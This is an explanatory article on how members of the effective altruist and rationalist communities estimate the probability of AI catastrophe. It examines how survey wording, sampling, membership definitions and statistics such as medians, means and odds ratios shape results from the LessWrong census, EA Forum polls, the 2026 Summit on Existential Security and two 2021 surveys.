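# Effective altruist and rationalist community membership and estimates of AI catastrophe

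## Who belongs to the communities, and what a stated probability of doom measures

Effective altruism and the rationalist community are two overlapping movements, both strongest in the English-speaking world, whose members take an unusual interest in the chance that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Members usually give this a higher probability than AI researchers and forecasters outside the movements do. Such an estimate is commonly called P(doom), LessWrong shorthand that newspapers and company executives picked up in 2023. Comparing P(doom) between groups requires deciding who counts as a member and what "doom" covers.

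### The communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. It took its name in 2011 and has its own charities, funders, conferences, local groups and discussion site, the EA Forum. Much of its work, such as funding global health programmes and campaigning against factory farming, has nothing to do with computers. One wing works on threats to human survival, including AI.

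The rationalist community grew up around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009, and Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten. Rationalists want to reason better, so they study cognitive biases, state their beliefs as probabilities and try to revise them as evidence comes in. People with this habit will also put a probability on human extinction, which many outsiders decline to do. Published outsider figures therefore leave out some of the people who think the question has no sensible numerical answer.

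Both communities overlap with AI safety, which is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Several early AI safety organisations came out of the two communities, and donors with EA views still fund much of the work. Some people belong to all three groups, and many LessWrong readers also call themselves effective altruists. But a rationalist who reads LessWrong regularly may write accounting software and do no AI safety work, and a university researcher may work on AI safety by studying how image classifiers fail without knowing anyone in either community.

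### Ways to count a member

Neither community has a membership list, so some researchers ask people whether they consider themselves effective altruists or rationalists. Others ask whether people have been to a meetup, or how often they read or post on a forum.

Another way to identify community members is by employer. In 2021 a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. *Existential risk from AI survey results* lists the organizations where he looked for them: MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA. The choice of organizations affects the results, because MIRI staff gave by far the highest estimates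 and made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer. A sister survey from the same period left out the two companies and added several smaller groups, along with independent researchers whom those groups recommended. Of its 43 respondents with a stated employer, only 1 came from MIRI.

A researcher can also treat anyone with a grant from an EA-aligned foundation as a member. The last method is to let insiders decide who counts. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, polled the people they had invited. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication.

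These measures can disagree about a single person. Take Maya, an invented safety researcher at DeepMind.

| Measure | Maya's case | Is she a member? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Says no to both labels | No |
| Meetup attendance | Went to one EA meetup as a student | Yes, if one visit is enough |
| Forum use | Reads LessWrong most weeks, has never posted | Yes as a reader, no as a writer |
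| Employer | Works on safety at DeepMind | Yes, on the 2021 survey's list |
| Funding | An EA-aligned foundation paid for her doctorate | Yes |
| Invitation by insiders | Nobody asked her to the Summit | No |

Maya also publishes at machine-learning conferences, which makes her eligible for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research group AI Impacts sends this survey to authors at leading venues, and people often cite it for the outsiders' view. Her answer could therefore be counted in both the communities' estimates and the outsiders'.

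If members give higher estimates than outsiders, counting some members as outsiders raises the outsiders' figure and makes the gap look smaller than it is. Selective invitations have the opposite effect, because the organisers of a summit on existential risk choose people partly for holding the opinion that the poll then measures. A critic commenting on the Summit survey thought the organisers had selected heavily for the outlook of one cluster, which he named after its shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. He guessed that this cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the event had selected for certain views, which he considered fair given its subject, but doubted that its reading list had influenced the answers much. Another commenter named further clusters with their own views, including MIRI, the campaigners for a pause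 in AI development, academic machine learning, and Anthropic, so a result reported as "the community view" may be the view of whichever cluster chose the guests.

### The parts of the question

A P(doom) question specifies an event, a cause, a time limit and sometimes a condition. If any of these changes, the respondent's answer should often change too.

"Doom" may mean human extinction or disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over the future. Disempowerment is harder to define. Respondents to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", but they interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another excluded any future in which humans' considered preferences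 keep a major influence, even if no present-day humans are around.

Existential catastrophe is a broader category still. The sister survey of 2021 used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and any drastic, irreversible loss of the good future it could have had. A world where everyone lives comfortably but humanity never achieves most of what it could have may qualify. "Drastic" is open to interpretation. In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the survey's author said he would include the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value, and a commenter replied that the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for the loss of more than half. Both readings are reasonable, and a respondent who worries about middling outcomes would give quite different probabilities under each.

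The Summit question doesn't specify a cause, so its total includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One respondent gave nuclear war as an example of where most of their probability lay. In the 2021 survey, a slight change in the cause changed the answers. Respondents twice estimated the probability of a future with drastically less value than it could have had. The median was 20% when the loss came from too little technical safety research, and 30% when it came from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. One person who answered 26% and 66% explained that researchers might solve the technical problem, but the company that builds the system might then apply the solution badly or ignore it.

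A time limit lowers estimates most among people who expect the danger to arrive late. In the sister survey, the same respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for an existential catastrophe due to AI in the next 50 years and 10% with no time limit.

The conditions stated in a question can change a person's answer more than anything else. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard talk about extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded AI development". (Soares works at MIRI and co-wrote the book discussed at the talk.) Suppose someone thinks disaster is 80% likely if nobody intervenes, but also sees a 75% chance of effective intervention, which she trusts to remove the danger. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%. Either 80% or 20% could be reported as her P(doom).

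Maya can show how far this goes. She thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, by 2050. If that happens, she sees a 25% chance that humans permanently lose control of the future, whether or not they survive. If they lose control, she sees a 30% chance that everyone dies. To keep the sums simple, she expects any such outcome to follow before 2050 and sees no comparable danger from AI short of AGI. Three interviewers then ask her three questions:

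- If someone builds AGI by 2050, will humanity die out or permanently lose control? Her answer is 25%.
- Will AI cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2050? Her answer is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%.
- Will AI cause human extinction by 2050? Her answer is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%.

Maya has not changed her mind. If one group of people with her views were given the first wording and another the last, one group would look eight times as worried as the other even though they agreed.

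In the comments under the Summit survey, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time, over a span of up to 300 years. Multiplying the two estimates gives a roughly 9% chance of extinction. A reader who saw only the 35% figure would place Shlegeris in a different camp than a reader who saw only the 9% figure.

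The answer format may also affect the probabilities people give. Respondents to the 2021 survey entered a probability in an empty box, while those in the sister survey chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. After the 2021 survey, its author suspected that such a list leads people to think low answers are normal. He could not test this because the two surveys also had different respondents and questions.

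### Medians, means and odds

Suppose five people give their P(doom) as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 20%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the last person said 12% instead, the mean would fall to 6% and the median would stay the same. Low answers can't offset very high ones because an answer can be up to 95 points above 5% but at most 5 points below it.

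At the Summit, the median estimate was 25% and the mean 34%, with 9 of the 59 respondents at 70% or more. Those high estimates pull up the mean, so it overstates how worried the typical respondent was, but the median doesn't show that the very worried group exists. Either is a defensible summary, but when one group's mean is compared with another group's median, part of the gap comes from using different statistics.

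Odds ratios are better than subtraction for comparing small probabilities. Two people who answer 1% and 5% disagree far more than two who answer 50% and 54%, although both pairs differ by four percentage points. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so 1% becomes 1/99 and 5% becomes 5/95. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives an odds ratio of 5.2, compared with 1.2 for 54% and 50%. The odds ratio is also the same size whether one counts doom or survival, whereas a plain ratio changes from 5 for doom (5% against 1%) to 1.04 for survival (99% against 95%). Maya's answers of 25% and 3% have an odds ratio of almost 11, so a ratio of that size does not necessarily reflect a clash of worldviews.

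### Three explanations, and three kinds of expertise

Some of the gap between members and outsiders may remain even when both answer the same question. Founders who already feared AI may have set the agenda and attracted people inclined to agree with them. Members and outsiders may also start from different assumptions, such as how soon AGI will arrive or how hard it will be to control, and so reach different estimates from the same evidence. Or members may have better arguments because they have thought about the question for longer, and outsiders would raise their estimates if they did the same. More than one of these explanations could be true, since founders could have recruited people to assumptions that happen to be correct.

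Researchers could test the last explanation by comparing members with outsiders of similar expertise, but "similar expertise" has at least three meanings. The obvious one is skill in machine learning, which is why surveys such as ESPAI go to conference authors. They know how the systems work and what current methods can do. It is less clear that this equips them to judge how governments, companies and much more capable machines will behave decades from now, and many may have given the matter little thought before the survey.

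A forecasting record is evidence of a different ability. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as two groups with distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups did badly on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored well above expectations on several standard tests, and the superforecasters underestimated progress more than the specialists did. A good record on questions that resolve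 within a year or two is weak evidence of skill on a question about 2100.

Members most often claim expertise in the arguments about AI risk. This kind of expertise is also the hardest to separate from agreement with the conclusion, because people who find the arguments weak seldom spend years on them. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms and doubt that AGI is near tend to call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. A sample of people who know the case for doom in detail will therefore over-represent people it convinced, even if the case is bad.

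## What ordinary members of the communities estimate

The LessWrong census is the best-documented source on ordinary members' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, although its main question covers all causes, not just AI. The larger surveys of Astral Codex Ten readers and of effective altruists are better known for other questions. Polls on the two communities' forums sometimes include questions specifically about AI, but few people answer them.

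### The LessWrong census

Volunteers have run the census on and off since 2009. Turnout peaked at 3,083 in 2016, fell to 61 in 2020, recovered to 558 in 2023 and then halved to 279 in 2024. The 2023 call for responses went out on 2 December, according to LessWrong's *Surveys* page, and the form stayed open for 32 days. The 2023 and 2024 censuses therefore reflect opinion around the turn of each year, well before the AI systems of 2026.

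In 2023, 28.2% of those who answered the question considered themselves members of the effective altruism community, 34.7% chose "sorta" and 37.1% said no. A year later the shares were 26.0%, 30.6% and 43.4%. Not all respondents are AI specialists. In 2024, 47.3% said they did not belong to the AI alignment community (people trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), and the organiser said he skips most of the site's posts about AI.

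The sample still leans towards committed members. In 2024 about half the respondents had taken an earlier census, up from 31% the year before. More than a quarter had written at least one post that reached LessWrong's front page, which the organiser attributed to the kind of person who fills in his survey. Casual readers who visit about once a month will probably either miss the survey or not fill it in.

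The 2023 question about catastrophe was easy to misread. Its heading was "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", but it asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The median answer was 65%, which implies a 35% chance of catastrophe. Some respondents may have answered the heading instead. Someone who thought catastrophe was 20% likely should have answered 80%, and if they wrote 20%, their answer would be counted as an 80% chance of catastrophe.

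For 2024 the organiser reversed the question, asking people to estimate the chance that humanity will *not* make it to 2100 without such a catastrophe. This matched the heading but introduced a double negative, and one respondent asked him to word it without negatives. The table converts the 2023 answers so that both rows give the chance of catastrophe.

| Census | Answers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
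|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (converted) | 493 | 20% | 35% | 70% | 42% |
| 2024 | 236 | 10% | 30% | 65% | 39% |

The two rows are close enough to suggest that most people understood the question both times. If most of the 2023 respondents had answered the heading rather than the question, their median chance of catastrophe would have been 65%, and it would have had to fall by more than half in a year when nothing obvious made the world look safer. The small drop between the censuses is not good evidence that people became less worried, because chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference in the mean with samples of this size, and the two censuses also reached different people.

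The census question names no cause, so it can't show how much of the 30% median reflects risk from AI. But if respondents' beliefs are consistent, they must think AI killing more than 90% of humanity by 2100 is no more likely than that many deaths from any cause, so the sample's median for AI alone can't be above 30%. This upper limit does not apply to disempowerment. Respondents who expect AI to take permanent control of humanity without killing most people would leave that outcome out of their answers, and their P(doom) might be much higher than the number they gave in the census.

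Ordinary members look about as worried as the leaders polled before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, whose median was 25%. The odds ratio between the two medians is only about 1.3. Both questions covered every cause up to 2100, but the leaders' question included bloodless takeovers, which the census left out, and the census included disasters that kill 90% of people and leave the rest to rebuild. The comparison supports only the conclusion that high estimates are not confined to people whose careers depend on the problem.

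Members also disagree widely with one another, so a single figure for "what rationalists think" hides much of the variation. In 2024, a quarter of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or less and another quarter put it at 65% or more. The odds at the upper quartile are about 17 times those at the lower. In 2023, respondents also rated the claim that warnings of an imminent end of the world are always exaggerated. The median was 2 on a five-point scale, indicating disagreement, but at least a quarter chose 4 or 5.

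Respondents expect powerful AI early enough to matter for a question about 2100. In both years, their median estimate for the Singularity was 2040. The Singularity is the hypothetical point at which technology begins to advance too fast for people to follow or control. In 2023, the median estimate for when AI would be able to do the intellectual work of human experts was 2030. That question was worded loosely enough that 31 of the 425 respondents answered 2023 or earlier, and the organiser conceded that they had a point.

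### How far to trust the numbers

LessWrong readers are more used to writing down probabilities than most people, but that doesn't make the probabilities accurate. The census includes a few checks. In 2023 respondents guessed the weight of the Mars rover Opportunity and gave their confidence that the guess was within 10% of the truth. Their average confidence was 22%, and about 12% of them were right. In 2024 they guessed the number of interconnected rail stations in greater Tokyo, with an average confidence of 20%, and none of roughly 240 people came within 10%. Both results suggest overconfidence, but two trivia questions are weak evidence, and the organiser thought the Tokyo question was too vague about what counts as a station.

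He also scored 80 people on about half a dozen forecasts from the 2023 census, including whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024. He used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. The average was 0.21 overall and 0.20 among people who had spent more than five years in the community. The organiser did not trust this difference, and half a dozen questions are too few to establish it.

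In 2024 the organiser also tested whether respondents' estimates were consistent. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own, yet people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. The organiser split respondents by whether their birthday was odd or even. One group estimated the chance of certain tariffs under Donald Trump and, separately, the chance of certain government spending cuts, and the means were 36% and 23%. The other group estimated the chance of both together, and their mean was 26%, higher than the first group's mean for the cuts alone. A gap that small could be due to chance, and the medians for the cuts and for the combination were both 20%, so the test doesn't show whether LessWrong readers make this error.

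A census answer of 30% should therefore be read as "worryingly likely, probably less than even", and a change of a few points from one year to the next needs no explanation. None of this means that members' estimates of catastrophe are too high or too low.

The organiser wants to ask the catastrophe question in identical words every year, since answers to a question with a fixed deadline should gradually fall as the deadline approaches. So far the wording has changed, and the sample may change too. He wrote in *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025) that he copied the 2024 questions with some changes for the latest edition, and tried to reach the wider rationalist diaspora as well as users of the site. The form was to stay open until at least 7 January 2026, according to the invitation that followed, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025). He also invited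 people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent", partly because they would make a good control group. They would be better than no comparison group, but people who answer a LessWrong census are hardly typical of outsiders.

### Readers of Astral Codex Ten

Scott Alexander's survey of his blog's readers is more than ten times the size of either recent census. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), 5,975 people took part and about 5,500 let him publish their answers. The findings he highlighted concern long COVID, architecture, crime and the effects of ayahuasca, and none concern the risk from AI.

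The survey still shows how loosely Astral Codex Ten readers are attached to either community. In 2025, 11.9% of respondents identified as effective altruists, 33.5% chose "sorta" and 54.7% said no. For "Less Wronger or rationalist", the figures were 12.7%, 43.6% and 43.6%. A researcher who counted every reader as a member would include many people who reject both labels.

Still, the 656 readers who called themselves effective altruists outnumber all respondents to the 2023 LessWrong census. Alexander put the public answers online in a spreadsheet that omits or groups some of the more identifying questions. Researchers can use it to compare people who accept a label with people who don't on any AI questions it contains, since both groups answered the same form at the same time. These readers share a blog and probably much of their information, so a difference between the groups would be evidence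 about identification in particular. It could not show that identification caused the difference, because people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to adopt the label.

The two surveys are also not independent. In *2022 Survey Results*, which covers that year's LessWrong census, 88 of the 184 people who answered the question had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey. Any agreement between the surveys about a risk would be partly due to the same people answering both.

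### Why a high priority is not a high probability

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, the regular survey of effective altruists. In its question about causes, respondents rate how much priority each cause should get, including AI risk. A high rating for AI risk doesn't necessarily mean that respondents expect doom, though people sometimes read it that way. The importance of working on a problem depends on how likely the problem is, how much is at stake, and how much difference the work would make.

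Suppose two invented members, Priya and Ben, each have 100 million dollars to give away, and both believe that spending it on malaria nets would save 20,000 lives. Priya thinks there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, and that spending the money on safety research would cut the chance to 1.98%. The expected saving is 0.0002 × 8 billion, or 1.6 million lives, so she ranks AI first. Ben thinks the chance is 40%, but he expects the companies to ignore the research and thinks the money would lower the chance by only one in a million. His expected saving is 8,000 lives, so he buys the nets. A survey of priorities would suggest that Priya is more worried about AI, although Ben's P(doom) is twenty times hers.

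If Priya also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction, she can put AI first at a far smaller probability of extinction. A member may also rate a cause highly for reasons unrelated to the size of the problem, such as because few other donors support it or because she has the right skills.

*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked EA Forum readers whether they agreed that current AI systems can suffer. One commenter, Michael Dickens, thought the question should have been how much the suffering would matter in expectation. He considered the probability low but the expected importance high. The poll also included a statement comparing work on existential risk with work on s-risk, the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. A footnote explained that the statement concerned the best use of the next dollar, regardless of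 which area matters more overall.

The same confusion affects a dispute about how much effective altruists care about the far future. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed effective altruists and found them lukewarm on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A reply cited EA Survey data showing that highly engaged members rank AI risk near the top.

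Both findings can be true, since they concern different people and different beliefs. An average over everyone who accepts the label includes many people whose only involvement is giving to global health charities. The highly engaged are a smaller group, and they are more likely to run the organisations, speak at the conferences and decide where the money goes. The average is therefore the better guide to what a typical effective altruist thinks, but predictions of what the movement will do should give more weight to the highly engaged.

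A person can also put AI risk first without being a longtermist. Someone who thinks AI may kill her children in the 2040s has reason to prioritize it whatever she believes about the value of people in the distant future. The 2023 LessWrong census offers some evidence that this combination is common. Respondents rated how much they identified with several labels on a seven-point scale, and the median for "longtermist" was 4, the midpoint, compared with 6 for "rationalist". The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the same census was 35%. Lukewarm longtermism therefore isn't a sign of a low P(doom), and highly engaged members may rank AI risk high without thinking catastrophe is likely. Determining how more and less engaged members differ on the risk itself would require asking members at every level of engagement for a probability.

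### Polls on the forums

Several EA Forum authors have embedded polls about AI in their posts. In one end-of-year poll on doom from AGI, readers first marked the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The scale ran from mass suffering, through extinction and various AI takeovers, to a world with more wealth and much more inequality. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

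Respondents then estimated the risk, assuming that someone builds AGI. Among 12 respondents, the median chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life was 15%. The medians for disempowerment without mass death and for overall P(doom) were also 15%, but only five to seven people answered each of those questions. The same few people gave a median of 1% as the lowest P(doom) at which developing AGI becomes unacceptable. Taken at face value, a typical respondent's estimate of the risk is fifteen times the lowest level they consider unacceptable.

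For some participants, the estimate depended heavily on the definition of doom. One put mass death at 15% and disempowerment without it at 60%, and regarded even a gentle AI takeover as doom if it prevented humans from settling space. His P(doom) was about 75% by his own definition and 15% by the definition most of the others chose. A critic in the comments thought the milder scenarios on the scale were barely worth considering, because people who have lost all power and stand in the way of those who have it end up dead. The two definitions would therefore give him nearly the same number. He also complained that the poll, which was meant to be quick, contained 25 question marks and would take many hours to answer properly.

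An older poll, run jointly on the EA Forum and LessWrong, asked respondents for the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of several date ranges. A person's overall P(doom) is the chance that AGI arrives in each range multiplied by the risk if it does, summed over all the ranges. For example, someone might see a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 with a 60% risk, a 60% chance of AGI later with a 40% risk, and a 10% chance that it never comes. Her total is 0.18 + 0.24, or 42%. If quick progress leads her to raise the chance of AGI by 2035 to 60% and lower the chance of it coming later to 30%, her total rises to 48%, even though her estimate of the risk in each range hasn't changed.

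The pollster put the overall risk at about 50% and thought that the date of AGI's arrival mattered a fair bit, though not overwhelmingly. A later arrival would give researchers more time for technical work and for training newcomers. It might also put AGI in the hands of rivals who care less about safety and are harder to reach an agreement with. The responses have the usual problems. One reader asked which definition of AGI to use, and another accidentally voted twice because he had not realised that the polls on the two sites were the same.

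For the alignment polls of July 2026, Brazilek and colleagues put their statements to a panel of 14 alignment researchers as well as to the forum's readers, and planned to compare the answers in a later report. The panel includes Scott Alexander, so it is partly made up of prominent insiders. The comparison could show whether specialists' views differ from those of the people who read them, but it could show little about the gap between members and outsiders.

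These polls measure agreement with a statement, which is harder to interpret than a probability. Vasco Grilo, a forum user, complained that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He recommended making the questions precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting site that requires clear rules for deciding each question's result, but admitted that fewer people would then take part. Jonah Woodward, who co-wrote the polls, accepted that there was a trade-off. One respondent to the same polls had first read a statement backwards, and another changed an answer considerably after an organiser's comment showed him what the organisers had meant.

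Even a perfectly worded forum poll can be biased by who chooses to answer it. In a hypothetical forum of 10,000 readers, 1,000 are very worried about AI. If 5% of the worried readers vote and only 0.5% of the others do, the poll collects 50 worried votes and 45 unworried ones. More than half the voters are very worried, compared with a tenth of the readers. Ten times as many voters at the same rates would give the same wrong result with a narrower margin of error. The bias could also run the other way if people who have already made up their minds about AI catastrophe are tired of being asked.

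Alexander's own survey revealed a bias of this kind. Astral Codex Ten reported that 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, although the comments under his posts about crime would have led him to think his readers wanted the harshest possible sentences. Public polls on AI draw on the same sort of people who write comments, and voters can usually see how the argument is going before they vote.

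Small polls also have sampling error. Even if the 12 people who estimated the chance of mass death had been a random sample of forum readers, the 95% interval for the true median among readers would have run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. A median of 15% from such a poll is compatible with a much lower or much higher median among members.

The poll shows that some effective altruists leave disempowerment out of "doom" and some don't. It can't establish that most leave it out, because only 21 readers responded and they were self-selected.

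## What people working on AI risk within the communities estimate

The most recent estimates from people who work on AI risk are the 59 published answers from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, which put the chance of catastrophe at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Attendees disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 14% to 50% and the extremes at 5% and 95%.

The question covered every cause, not just AI, so an attendee who put AI at 20% and an engineered pandemic at 6%, and thought the two were independent, should have answered about 25%.

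The attendees' views on spending give some idea of which dangers they had in mind. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, for example in a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control themselves. They may still think misaligned AI is likely and believe it already gets enough attention. But some attendees may have counted rule by an AI-equipped dictator as "human disempowerment", which an outsider asked only about AI systems escaping control would leave out.

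The median attendee gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2033. Attendees who expected this sooner tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected timing account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

### Objections to the Summit survey

The critic who thought the Summit had selected for one cluster's outlook also objected to the organisers giving guests memos by some of the cluster's central figures, polling the guests, and then presenting the results as agreement among leaders. An organiser replied that the team had recommended particular memos only at the start and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes, and that some of the recommended ones then did poorly. Many attendees had probably also answered the poll before reading any memos, though the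 organiser did not have full data on this.

The memos the critic had in mind argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, so they matter more for the answers about spending than for the 25%. The guest list could have affected every answer. Another commenter had listed five groups, and an attendee thought about half of them were decently represented. Better representation could move the median either way, since more academics might lower it and more MIRI staff would almost certainly raise it.

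The commenter who listed the groups was more concerned that a meeting this large includes many people who aren't leaders. The commenter thought a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI and Dan Hendrycks from academic machine learning. Both have publicly given estimates above 80%, so inviting such critics would not necessarily make the results less alarming.

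### Two surveys published in 2021

The 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk and its sister survey reached similar people but got quite different answers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI collected responses to the first in May 2021 and reported them in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. Researchers in AI safety and governance answered the sister survey in August 2020. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports only part of its results, but a member of the team gave the overall estimate in a comment to Bensinger.

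| | Bensinger | Clarke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 44 of about 117 | 75 of 135 |
| Question | Two, on too little technical safety research and on AI not doing what its deployers intended | One, on existential catastrophe due to AI |
| Median | 20% and 30% | 10% |
| Mean | About 30% and 40% | 23% |

The odds ratio between 30% and 10% is almost 4. The wording of the questions should have produced a difference in the opposite direction. Clarke and colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including those caused by deliberate misuse or by wars that AI makes worse. A commenter noticed that this even includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented, if anyone had built one. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said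 so in the instructions.

Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. That is roughly a subset of what Clarke and colleagues asked about, so, as a member of their team told Bensinger, their survey should have produced higher probability estimates than his.

Another of their questions roughly shows the size of the mismatch. It asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios. The median respondent assigned 50% in total to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals that people don't share. Half of 10% is 5%, compared with 30% for the closest question in Bensinger's survey. The 5% is approximate because medians don't multiply exactly, but matching the questions makes the disagreement larger. Respondents' confidence in their answers about the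 scenarios was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Some of Bensinger's respondents may have read his question more broadly than he intended. One answered 50% but counted futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, since humanity would then miss out on what it could have provided. On the most plausible narrow reading, this person would have answered closer to 15%.

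MIRI's staff had a median of 70% on the second question, but they account for only part of the difference. Leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer lowers the mean from 40% to 28%, but the median only from 30% to 26%. OpenAI's respondents, whom Clarke and colleagues did not survey, also had a median of 26%, so including the company doesn't explain the high figure.

The remaining possible explanations are the answer format and several others that nobody has tested. Bensinger's survey grew out of an argument on the EA Forum, and he thought respondents who had followed it might have anchored on the numbers there. Others may have known he considered the risk high and wanted to please him. The member of the other team thought the cause was probably a combination of such effects, differences in wording and chance. Bensinger also pointed out that the other survey went to more small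 groups whose main focus isn't advanced AI.

Whatever the reason, the results of two surveys of largely the same profession, nine months apart, differed by an odds ratio of almost 4. A difference of that size between community members and outsiders could have equally mundane causes, especially if different researchers ran the two surveys and asked different questions.

Clarke and colleagues also asked about a world in which people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. The median estimate of catastrophe rose from 10% to 25%. Respondents seem to think that their communities' work prevents much of the danger, and their 10% estimate already includes the effect of that work. An outsider who thinks the work accomplishes little could also estimate 10% while being much less worried about the technology itself.

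In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander thought respondents to the Clarke survey were more worried than the AI experts in earlier surveys because they had already dedicated their careers to AI risk.

### How well insiders predicted their colleagues' answers

In 2017, before running his survey, Bensinger discussed the views of AI safety researchers with a researcher from outside MIRI. He then predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at the organisations he later surveyed, excluding Open Philanthropy, would see a more than 10% chance that researchers would fail to solve some technical safety problem and the future would permanently lose much of its value.

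Bensinger considered his first survey question reasonably close to this claim. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10%. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did. He thought opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but accepted that the result cast doubt on his original claim and that he should have hedged more when he repeated it.

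The threshold made his prediction look slightly less accurate than it was, because at least two of the technical researchers who counted against it had answered exactly 10%. Including them would bring the total to 13 of 19, or 68%, which is still lower than he predicted.

Michael Aird, a researcher who collects estimates of existential risk, made the opposite mistake. Before seeing the results, he predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the first question, but the actual figures were 30% and 20%. Both men knew the field well and still misjudged its views, so an insider's impression of what people in AI safety think is a poor substitute for asking them.

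### Lists of named people

One commenter on the Summit results put little trust in anonymous AI safety "experts". Several public lists name the person who gave each estimate, so readers can look up what that person meant.

Aird (2020) created the *Database of existential risk estimates* to collect every quantitative estimate he could find. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, he combined the studies from an academic literature review with estimates from elsewhere. Anyone can suggest additions. He had noticed that people kept citing an informal 2008 survey of catastrophic-risk researchers, which reportedly had only 13 participants, and he believed it had influenced his own choice of career. He hoped a wide range of estimates would keep readers from anchoring on any one of them, and he put a link to a blank copy first so that they could write down their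 own numbers before seeing anyone else's.

Aird warned that the database may be biased towards pessimism, because people who make such estimates are usually especially concerned about existential risk. Bensinger's results suggested that it might instead be biased towards optimism. They ranked around fourth highest when Aird compared them with about 15 earlier estimates in the database, although many of those estimates came from people at the same organisations.

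One explanation is that people give lower numbers in public. Bensinger suggested that someone who calls a risk likely sounds like a crank, while someone who calls it unlikely but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist. Another forum user noticed that he gave unusually low probabilities of transformative AI to people he thought would be put off by a high number. Aird was not convinced, because three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. Named estimates may therefore be higher or lower than what specialists privately believe.

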